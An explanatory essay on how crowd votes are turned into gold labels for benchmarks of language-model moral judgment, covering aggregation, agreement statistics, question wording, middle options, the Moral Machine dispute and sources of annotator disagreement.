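# Turning crowd moral judgments into ground-truth labels

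## How a moral scenario becomes a labeled test item

Researchers usually test how well a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) judges right and wrong by using a dataset. It contains thousands of short descriptions of things people do, each paired with an answer that the researchers count as correct. The model's score is the share of its answers that match. Developers also train models on such datasets so that the models learn to give the same answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, and the number of such papers was doubling about every 14 months.

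Someone has to create the answer key for an ethics test, because answers are not as easy to come by as they are in arithmetic. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) identifies four sources of material: the web, scholars, laypeople and other language models. Crowds supply much of it, either as workers who do small paid tasks on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or as forum members who vote on one another's conduct. Anyone whose judgment goes into a dataset is an *annotator*, paid or not, and the annotators who judged an item are its *panel*.

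### From a text to a stored answer

In the first of two invented items, a narrator writes, "I took twenty dollars from the charity jar on the counter while the cashier was in the back room." Suppose 95% of people would call this wrong. In the second, a narrator writes, "I missed my brother's wedding because a company could only interview me that day." Suppose 55% would call this wrong and 45% would not. An item's *label distribution* is the share of people who give each possible answer, so the jar item has a distribution of 95 to 5 and the wedding item has one of 55 to 45. The wedding item is a *contested item*, meaning that a large minority rejects the majority's answer.

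The scenario is written first, and its writer decides which details annotators see. An annotator can't tell from the wedding item whether the brother minded, or whether the narrator had been out of work for a year. The dataset's builder has to assume that people fill such gaps with the ordinary case. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) state this assumption openly for their dataset, ETHICS, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They count "I broke into a building" as wrong, although the narrator might be a firefighter.

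A question follows the scenario, for example "Did the narrator do something wrong?", with two permitted answers. Five annotators, say, answer it separately. All five answer "wrong" about the jar, while three answer "wrong" and two "not wrong" about the wedding, where a different five could easily have produced a majority for "not wrong". The votes are a sample from the label distribution, and five votes give only a rough estimate of it.

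Next the builder applies an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several votes into one label. The simplest is majority vote, which gives the label "wrong" whether the vote for "wrong" is five to zero or three to two. The builder records the result in a file as the item's *gold label*, the single answer that the dataset treats as correct, often just a 1 beside the text. If the builder keeps only that column, nobody who downloads the file can tell from the labels that the panel for the jar scenario was unanimous while the one for the wedding was split.

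Real votes are also reduced to a single label. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) prints a record from its dataset, Scruples, about someone who shut the door on a salesman before he could speak. Seven forum members blamed the salesman and none blamed the narrator. Clausen and colleagues reprint another record, about a smoker who took the stairs to avoid a homeless man in a wheelchair who was approaching smokers one after another. Four members blamed the smoker and seven blamed the other man. Both records are labeled OTHER (the other person is in the wrong), and in a two-valued version the smoker's label becomes RIGHT. Scruples keeps the vote counts next to the label, so the four dissenting votes are still visible.

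In the last step, developers use the label to train or score a model. In training, a developer gives the model the text, compares the probability it assigns to "wrong" with the gold label, and adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the gap. A gold label of 1 trains the model toward certainty in both the wedding and the jar scenarios. In scoring, a model gets one point for matching the label and nothing for a mismatch. Hendrycks and colleagues trained several models on one part of ETHICS and scored them on another. The best of these on everyday moral judgments, RoBERTa-large, matched the label on 90.4% of the ordinary test set and 63.4% of a harder set, which the team had assembled from items that other models got wrong.

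These figures measure how often a model's answer matches the label. A model that answers "not wrong" about the wedding loses one point, as it would for excusing the theft, even though 45% of people would give the same answer about the wedding.

### How much the annotators agree

*Inter-annotator agreement* is how often different annotators give the same answer. For a single item, the label distribution determines it. Two annotators picked at random agree about the jar with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. They agree about the wedding with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.505, which is close to the 0.5 expected if both answered by tossing a coin.

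Across a whole dataset, raw agreement can flatter. If nearly every scenario describes something bad, two annotators who answer "wrong" out of habit will agree most of the time without reading a word. The *kappa* statistics correct for this. For two annotators the formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance if each had kept to their own overall proportion of "wrong" answers but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means no more than chance, and it can go below zero.

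Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 scenarios and each answers "wrong" to 90 of them. They agree on 88, with both answering "wrong" to 84 and "not wrong" to 4. By chance they would both answer "wrong" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both "not wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The annotators are therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, even though 88% looks excellent. Had each answered "wrong" to half the items, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Versions of kappa for larger panels apply the same principle by averaging over pairs of annotators.

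Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking annotators in India relabel each short everyday scenario in the ETHICS test set, and the majority of the ten matched the stored label 93.9% of the time. That raw rate includes matches that would occur by chance. Workers had written these scenarios in pairs, one wrong and one not, so the two labels were probably about equally common. If they were, agreement corrected for chance would be near 0.88, which is still high. The team suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings, and that cultural differences accounted for a small part.

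### Two ways to read "wrong"

A gold label can be a report of how people judge an act or a claim about the act itself. The label "wrong" on the wedding item could mean that most of the panel called the act wrong. That is a claim in *descriptive ethics*, which studies how people judge without taking a position on whether they judge correctly. The label could also mean that the narrator ought not to have done it, which is a claim in *normative ethics*, the study of what makes an act right or wrong.

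The choice between a descriptive and a normative label matters little for the jar but a lot for the wedding. Someone in the 45% who has seen the votes can accept the descriptive label and reject the normative one without contradiction. The descriptive label is also incomplete until somebody adds whose judgment it reports and when that judgment was made. A normative label doesn't need these details, or at least most people who make moral claims don't think it does.

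Dataset builders differ on whether their labels are meant to describe people's moral judgments or to state what is right. Lourie and colleagues state the descriptive aim of predicting whom a given community would hold to be in the wrong, and they warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. Hendrycks and colleagues are less clear. They write of predicting widespread moral judgments, which sounds descriptive. But they also distinguish their everyday-morality task from earlier tests of what *is* because it tests knowledge of what *should be*, citing David Hume for the distinction. Clausen and colleagues object that crowdworkers turned the ethical theories into test items, and that the result is in effect descriptive data.

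This seems correct about the labels themselves. No step between the vote and the saved label could turn a report of opinion into a finding about right and wrong. A partial reply is that the ETHICS team avoided divisive topics and dropped items on which annotators disagreed, and that hardly anyone would dispute the remaining labels, whether they are read as reports of opinion or as findings about right and wrong. This reply doesn't help with the wedding scenario.

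Clausen and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets. For nine, the builders named or implied an ethical theory but never defined it, and eight more had no stated theoretical basis. For three datasets, the reviewers could not tell whether the data were normative or descriptive.

### Three datasets that supply the rest

**ETHICS** holds more than 130,000 examples in five parts, which cover justice, virtue, duty, utilitarianism and everyday moral intuition. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of them. In the everyday part, a scenario is labeled "wrong" if the narrator clearly should not have done what they describe, and "not wrong" otherwise. For example, talking loudly in a crowded cinema is "wrong" and bringing a passport to a flight is "not wrong". For the roughly 10,000 short scenarios in this part, each worker wrote one in which the narrator does something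 clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong, so the writer had an answer in mind before other workers relabeled both. About 11,000 longer scenarios come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The other parts have their own labels. In the justice part, for instance, workers wrote claims about what someone deserves, and "I deserve a check from the government because I need to buy a boat" is labeled "unreasonable".

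**Scruples** draws on the same forum, with posts from November 2018 to April 2019. Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 posts with 626,714 verdicts, a median of eight per post. Forum members choose among five verdicts: the author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the post gives too little information. The gold label is the verdict with the most votes. It assigns blame within a conflict, which differs slightly from judging an act, since a narrator who was a little rude may avoid blame because the other person was much worse. The Scruples team counted members who replied directly to the post with a verdict, while the ETHICS team added up the upvotes on those replies, so the same post could have quite different tallies in the two datasets. Scruples also has a second part, 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the posts, in which Mechanical Turk workers picked the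 less ethical action. For one pair, all five annotators thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

**Social Chemistry 101** consists of about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". Crowdworkers wrote the rules in response to situations taken from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum for confessions, the newspaper advice column Dear Abby, and a collection of short everyday stories. Each rule joins an action to a judgment, and the worker wrote both. One situation reads, in full, "asking my so to eat like a normal human being" ("so" is short for significant other). The worker wrote that it is wrong to make fun of your partner's eating habits. The worker inferred the mockery, and the label applies to the mockery. Fifty annotators labeled each of 400 rules, 100 from each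 source, which is enough to estimate a label distribution. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses these 400 rules. The researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income, which the public release leaves out.

### What later datasets inherit

ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101 matter more than their age would suggest, because other builders keep reusing them. Clausen and colleagues mapped which of their 45 datasets derive from which, and they write that the "vast majority" go back to these three. Their own table supports a slightly weaker claim. It puts 27 of the 45, including the three sources, in a group that shares material, and lists 18 as independent. Three of the 27 appear to be linked only to each other, through a set of dilemmas that scholars wrote, which would leave 24, still more than half.

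For two of the sources the survey's text spells out the main lines of descent:

| Reused material | Later datasets |
|---|---|
| ETHICS scenarios and labels | MMLU, MMMLU, Global-MMLU, BIG-bench, EMoTES-3K, DFAR, GenMO, TrustLLM, SafetyBench |
| Social Chemistry 101 rules, taken over directly | Moral Stories, Contrastive Moral Stories, Moral Bias Probe, HistoiresMorales, Commonsense Norm Bank, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, GenMO, TrustLLM, SafetyBench |
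| Social Chemistry 101 rules, as examples for writing new ones | Moral Integrity Corpus, Moral Consistency Corpus, CMoralEval |

GenMO, TrustLLM and SafetyBench all draw on both ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. Their labels therefore rest partly on the same annotators' votes, so similar scores on two of them are not fully independent confirmation of a result. It is also hard to find out who those annotators were, because ETHICS was released with no demographic information about them and Social Chemistry 101 with little, and later datasets cannot recover details that were never recorded.

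The longest chain from scenario to test item runs through MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers many school and university subjects. Its moral section, built from ETHICS, presents two scenarios and asks which, if either, is clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the United States in 2020". OpenAI published a translated version of MMLU, called MMMLU, and Global-MMLU took ten of its fourteen human-translated languages directly from MMMLU. Clausen and colleagues compared the French and German texts of one item, which share a single entry in the answer key. The narrator turns up the radio to make as much noise as the neighbor in the French text, but to keep the neighbor from sleeping in the German.

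## How question wording and answer options shape the votes

The French and German versions of the radio item differ because a translator changed the scenario. Changing only the question can affect the votes just as much. The wedding item divides people 55 to 45 when the question is "Did the narrator do something wrong?" and the only answers are "wrong" and "not wrong". With a different question, the same people might divide 40 to 60. Before anyone votes, the builder has to choose a moral word, a form of answer, whether to allow a middle option, an order for the items, and whether annotators can see how others voted. Researchers have tested how each of these choices affects the votes.

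### The moral word

Voters can think it was wrong to miss the wedding without blaming the narrator, perhaps because the narrator had been out of work for a year. They can also think it was wrong but not "impermissible", a word that suggests a rule against it. When the question is "Who is in the wrong?", as on r/AmItheAsshole, voters also have to compare the narrator with the brother.

Psychologists have tested whether the wording of a moral question affects people's answers. In one experiment, 740 adults in the United States read 15 short scenarios and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong". Each participant saw the same adjective throughout ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"), with or without "morally" in front of it. Average disapproval was 5.81 for "wrong" and 5.45 for "blameworthy", with the other two in between.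 Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57. The choice of adjective mattered more for taboo acts without a victim, such as incest between adult siblings, which scored 6.17 with "wrong" and 5.60 with "blameworthy". It made no detectable difference for deceit, drunk driving or keeping money from a lost wallet.

The experimenters called the influence of wording negligible, partly because no average crossed the middle of the scale. That is a fair conclusion for psychologists comparing averages, but someone building labels needs a yes or no on every item. A shift of a third of a point doesn't change the label on the jar item, since hardly anyone is undecided about it. On the wedding item, the majority answer depends on which word the question uses if six people in a hundred would say "wrong" but not "blameworthy".

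A second experiment, with 660 participants, used dilemmas in which someone commits a small wrong to prevent a greater harm. Participants judged the act more harshly when asked whether the person *should* do it, or whether it was the *best action*, than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable. They also condemned an act more when told that it carried a four-year jail sentence (4.37 on a seven-point scale) than when told that it was legal (3.35). Whether the act was legal explained nearly twice as much of the variation in "impermissible" ratings as in any of the others. This last result is weak evidence, because it disappeared when the experimenters grouped the answers by dilemma instead of by participant. But if "impermissible" does make people think of the law, a builder who uses the word will widen the gap between the jar, where the narrator committed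 a crime, and the wedding.

### Yes or no, a scale, or a pair

Annotators who compare two acts don't need to agree on how bad an act must be to count as wrong, which makes high agreement easier to get. The five Scruples annotators who thought it worse to hush a toddler's family than to put parsley on a roommate's eggs could all have believed that neither act was wrong. A yes-or-no question requires each annotator to decide what counts as wrong, while with a scale the dataset's builder decides by choosing the rating above which an act is labeled "wrong".

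The most detailed evidence on answer formats comes from research on hate speech, where annotators also read a short text and decide whether a loaded word applies to it. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 US-based annotators to one of five layouts of the same task. Every layout used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and three annotators labeled each tweet in each layout.

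| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

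Annotators applied each label least often when they ticked boxes on a single screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. In the two layouts that presented the labels in separate rounds, annotators applied each label more often when it came first, perhaps because they were tired by the second round.

The majority labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. For hate speech, agreement between the majority labels from any two layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. Three new annotators using the same layout would also have produced some different majorities, so the percentages in the table, each based on about 9,000 judgments, are better evidence of the layout's effect.

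The team then trained language models on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate, at 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other layouts.

Using language models as annotators, as some builders now do, doesn't avoid the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The models mostly reproduced their own labels when a design was repeated exactly, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Just asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Across designs, the share of tweets with a given label had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points for the models, compared with about 3 points for the human annotators in the five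 layouts above. This comparison is rough because the human and machine designs differed.

### Adding a middle option

Suppose ten people judge the wedding. When the only options are "wrong" and "not wrong", six choose "wrong" and four choose "not wrong", so majority vote gives the label "wrong". If the same people, with their opinions unchanged, can also answer "it could go either way", three of the six choose that instead, because they had only leaned toward "wrong", and so does one of the four. That leaves three votes for "wrong", three for "not wrong" and four in the middle, so no answer has a majority. Dropping the middle votes gives a tie at three each, and splitting them evenly gives a tie at five each.

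In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described the patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin. Both groups answered the same 15 questions.

The second group chose the coin 30% of the time. On one question, the forced group voted 54 to 6, which looks like consensus. With the coin available, the vote was 22 to 5, and 35 people chose the coin. On another question, the forced group voted 55 to 5, while the second group voted 29 to 4, with 29 choosing the coin. When people have to pick a side, a 90% majority can therefore consist largely of people who only slightly prefer the same option. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are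 identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin chose to.

In this experiment, close forced votes didn't identify the questions on which people were undecided. One question divided the forced group 43 to 17, yet only 9 of the 62 people in the other group chose the coin flip. Across all 15 questions, the correlation between the size of the forced minority and the number of coin flips, calculated from the published counts, is zero to two decimal places. Fifteen questions are too few to rule out a relation in general, but a builder who has only the forced votes can't tell a question that people find hard from one on which they hold firm and opposite views.

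Votes collected with a coin-flip option can't be converted into the votes people would cast if they had to choose a patient. In a study by McElfresh and colleagues, the group that had to choose gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patients. In the group that could flip a coin, the figure was 89% if the flips are thrown out and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. The researchers rejected both conversions statistically.

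This is partly because people choose the coin for different reasons. In a second survey, the team fitted several models of indecision to each participant's answers. Among those who ever used the coin, the model that fitted best was one in which people flip when the patients seem nearly equal for 27%, and one in which they flip when both patients have strong claims for 21%. "Both", "neither", "equal" and "I need more information" are thus different answers, and a builder who merges them under "unsure" loses the distinction. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models rarely choose a coin flip when offered one.

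Researchers can also remove middle options after the vote. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the five verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole to two classes. It counted "everybody is at fault" as a verdict against the narrator and "nobody is at fault" as a verdict in the narrator's favor, and left out requests for more information. A member who blames the narrator and the other person equally then counts the same as one who blames only the narrator.

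### The Moral Machine dispute

The best-known argument over a missing option is about the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. About 2.3 million people made some 40 million decisions. For each decision, visitors had to pick one of two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing a child or swerving and killing a woman. The outcomes varied along nine dimensions, including age, gender, social status and the number of lives, and the researchers estimated how much each influenced the choices. They reported strong preferences for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also found preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

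Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that they wanted the car to ignore differences such as gender. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain directly. One group had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women, in line with the Moral Machine's results. The others could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every dimension tested except the number of lives. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

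Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, printed with the criticism. They conceded that their visitors could not state a preference for equality. But they pointed out that a visitor who wanted the car to ignore age could ignore it in every choice, and that if millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference about age.

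Awad and colleagues objected mainly to the wording. Both of the original answers contained the word "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They suggested that an option to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less popular. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions with that wording.

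Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after 13 decisions. Each slider covered one dimension, such as saving the young versus saving the old, and its midpoint meant no preference. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender and fitness, but not for age, the number of lives, or whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. The sliders clearly contradicted the forced choices only on social status, where people who had tended to save high-status characters put the slider in the middle.

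The slider data have the advantage of size, and the midpoint had no wording to make it attractive. But each slider started at the position implied by the visitor's forced choices rather than at the midpoint, and people tend to stay near a starting position. Awad and colleagues partly answer this concern by showing that the pattern was the same among visitors who had moved a given slider.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argued in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "equal treatment" doesn't specify what a car should do. They replaced it with three rules that ignore personal features: take no action, choose at random, or alternate between victims. Their 102 participants accepted inaction 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

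| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering the feature (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues, average of three rules) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The dispute over gender is close to settled, because most people choose a neutral answer whenever they have one, however it is worded. The dispute over age is not close to settled. In the last study 59% wanted to save the child, so a majority vote would give the label "save the young" with the third wording, but "treat them alike" with the first two. The samples also differed, and the last was small, but the figures drop as Awad and colleagues had predicted.

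### Order and framing

An annotator usually judges many items in a row, and earlier items affect the judgments of later ones. The experiment with four adjectives included three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, but doing so kills one other person. In two versions the person flips a switch to divert the trolley, and in the third the person pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Average disapproval of the three acts was 3.73 when the simpler switch case came first and 4.90 when it came last. That difference is about three times the largest overall difference between adjectives.

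Expertise doesn't seem to reduce order effects. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the cases even influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. A follow-up experiment in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) added a forced delay for participants to think about other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effect. The philosophers were also as susceptible as other academics to framing, where the same outcome is described as either lives saved or lives lost.

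Question order affects judgments of the switch more than judgments of the footbridge. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) note that people treat the two cases alike more often when the footbridge comes first. Apparently, some people who have already condemned the push feel bound to condemn the switch too, while those who first approved the switch don't feel bound to approve the push. Judgments of the wedding item could shift in a similar way if it came right after a story about someone who abandoned a sick brother.

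Giving each annotator the items in a different random order keeps the order from biasing the whole panel in the same direction, but its effect then appears as disagreement between annotators. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) randomized the order for each annotator and suggests that the varying order explains some of the differences in their scores. One annotator had noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they scored the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have.

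### When annotators can see the verdicts

Paid annotators normally answer alone, but forum members can read earlier verdicts before posting their own. To measure how seeing others' opinions affects judgments, Chen and colleagues took 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, with 54,827 verdicts from its members, and recruited 2,159 people. Each participant judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of the forum had agreed with them, some saw how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, and some saw both. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged each dilemma again.

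A judgment counted as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or lost confidence in it. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group, where participants learned nothing new, and to 15.9% among participants who saw how the forum had divided, shown as percentages without any arguments. The effect was mostly on people who found themselves in the minority, 27.3% of whose judgments weakened, compared with 7.9% for people in the majority. Other participants became more confident. Where confidence had room to rise, it did so in 8.6% of judgments in the control group and in 20.9% to 25.9% in the other three groups.

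Eight verdicts in a forum thread are therefore not independent. The later ones probably lean toward the early majority, which makes a contested item look less contested than it is. The problem is likely worse for upvotes. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead, partly because upvotes tend to pile up on the majority or official verdict as voters follow one another. The ETHICS team used upvotes for its forum posts, so its agreement filter may have kept posts that would have divided members if they had voted alone.

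The forum still has an advantage, which is that its members see each other's reasons as well as the vote count. A person who changes a verdict because somebody pointed out an overlooked fact has probably improved it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish good revisions from bad ones, because these dilemmas have no independent answer to check against.

### Asking for a belief or imposing a rule

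A builder also has to decide whose standard the annotators should apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. *Descriptive* instructions invite annotators to give their own beliefs, while *prescriptive* instructions require them to apply the builder's written rule even if they disagree with it. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, and a researcher studying what people think needs descriptive ones.

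In one experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with a short definition instead of guidelines. Agreement among annotators (kappa) was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

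A split vote under descriptive instructions may simply show that people hold different views, but under prescriptive instructions it is a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. High agreement under prescriptive instructions shows that the rule is clear, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good. Suppose the guidelines state that missing a close relative's wedding is wrong except in an emergency, and that a job interview is not an emergency. A careful panel would then almost unanimously label it "wrong" to miss the wedding for an interview, even if 45% of its members privately disagreed.

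Instructions can also increase disagreement. For *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers asked 60 annotators about their lived experience and compared their labels with those of 44 others. The first group rated the items as more harmful on average (3.12 against 2.78), and its labels for the same item varied more. So even when builders want annotators' own views, the way they ask affects how much disagreement they find.

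Röttger and colleagues complain that most builders choose neither kind of instruction, and get labels that neither capture the range of people's beliefs nor reflect one consistently applied rule. This can easily happen even when the question seems to ask annotators to apply a standard. The third group got such a question, but its annotators disagreed as much as those who gave their personal feelings, and on much the same tweets. A one-line moral criterion, such as whether the narrator "clearly should not have" done something, is closer to that group's short definition than to detailed guidelines, so annotators who receive only that line will probably fall back on their own views.

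## Whether disagreement is error or genuine variation

Suppose five people answer from their own views and split three to two on the wedding item. The votes don't show why they split. One person may have clicked an answer without reading. Another may have skimmed the item and thought the narrator skipped the wedding for a party. Two careful readers may have filled in different facts, one picturing a brother who didn't mind and the other a brother who was heartbroken. Someone may be torn and answer differently from one day to the next. Others may have a settled view about whether family comes before work and would give the same answer every time.

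A builder has good reason to treat these cases differently. It makes sense to discard the careless vote, correct the misreading, add the missing fact to the scenario and count the torn person as undecided. But a settled difference in moral view is part of what a descriptive label is meant to report. To tell the cases apart, the builder needs more than one vote from each person:

| Cause of the split | What would reveal it |
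|---|---|
| Carelessness | The annotator also fails questions with an obvious answer |
| Misreading | The annotator's stated reason contradicts the text, and they withdraw the answer on a second look |
| Different assumptions about missing facts | The stated reasons mention things the text leaves out, and votes converge once the text supplies them |
| Wavering | The same person answers differently when asked again |
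| A settled difference in moral view | The person repeats the answer when asked again, accepts the same facts as the others, and judges related items in a consistent way |

If annotators take the wording of the question in different ways, asking for reasons would bring that out too.

### Carelessness and misreading

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Two of the 60 choices in each session were attention checks, in which the transplant would have shortened one patient's life. The team discarded any session in which the participant failed either check. Checks like these detect people who aren't reading at all, but not people who read the easy questions and rush the hard ones.

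A builder can learn more by asking the same annotators several questions about the same text. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) did this in *Moral Safety in LLMs* while preparing a test of whether language models treat demographic groups fairly. Three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options. In one, a teacher knows that a colleague and close friend bullies students, and can either stay silent or report it. The annotators decided which option was better for the person described (here the friend, who benefits from silence), whether the text portrayed that person positively, negatively or neutrally, and what should be done. They answered the last question twice, once before and once after reading a bad consequence of each option.

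| Question | Fleiss' kappa (agreement among all three) |
|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described? | 0.92 |
| Is the person good, bad or neutral? | 0.71 |
| What should be done, before reading the consequences? | 0.32 |
| What should be done, after reading them? | 0.36 |

Carelessness alone can't explain this contrast. Pairs of annotators agreed on who benefits in 96% of the dilemmas on average. If every mismatch was a slip, each annotator slipped about 2% of the time. If the three annotators otherwise thought alike, slips at that rate would also have produced about 96% agreement on what to do, but they agreed on 66% of the dilemmas before reading the consequences and 68% after. Misreading is also an unlikely explanation, since someone who had misunderstood the story would often get the beneficiary wrong.

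The annotators may have been less careful with a question whose answers nobody could check, and three people are too few to show how a population divides. The contrast also doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed because they imagined different facts, wavered, or held different moral views.

### Adding the missing facts

If people disagree because they have imagined different facts, stating the facts should increase agreement. When Shafiei and colleagues added text about consequences to their dilemmas, agreement rose only slightly, from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36. In the teacher's dilemma, for example, the text explained that silence would lead to dismissal for negligence and that reporting would end the friendship. This is a weak test, though, because the annotators had just committed to an answer, and the consequences may not have been the facts they had imagined differently.

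A larger experiment used a task unrelated to morality, natural language inference, in which annotators read one statement, the premise, and decide whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 items whose premises were captions of photographs. Five annotators judged each item from the caption and later from the photograph, which usually contains much more information. Disagreement fell on 63 items, rose on 85, and stayed the same on 77.

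Adding a fact can settle one question and open another, so the builder can't assume that a longer scenario will be less contested. If the wedding item stated that the brother had begged the narrator to come, readers who had pictured an indifferent brother might change their votes. Others might wonder why the narrator hadn't asked the company for another date.

Riedler and colleagues also asked for a reason and a confidence score with every label. Annotators rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 6 on items that split the panel three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items, so most didn't feel they were guessing. The team then compared each annotator's two reasons on the 170 items where the amount or makeup of the disagreement had changed. In 157 of 850 comparisons, the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. Two people who answer "wrong" about the wedding may also be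 objecting to different things.

### Asking the same person again

The kidney experiment is the most direct evidence on wavering in moral judgment. Boerstler and colleagues ran up to ten sessions with each participant over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they described patients by years of life gained, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterward, and weight. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the team varied the order of the patients and their features so that participants would be less likely to recognize the pairs. They designed three of the pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

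For each participant and pair, the team identified the patient the participant chose more often and calculated how often the participant chose that patient.

| Pair | Answers favoring the more popular patient | Answers matching the person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
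| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. In the smaller study of 19 participants, the rate was about 10% for the one pair that really divided people. Boerstler and colleagues also cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8% to 20% of participants switched between "should" and "should not" on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

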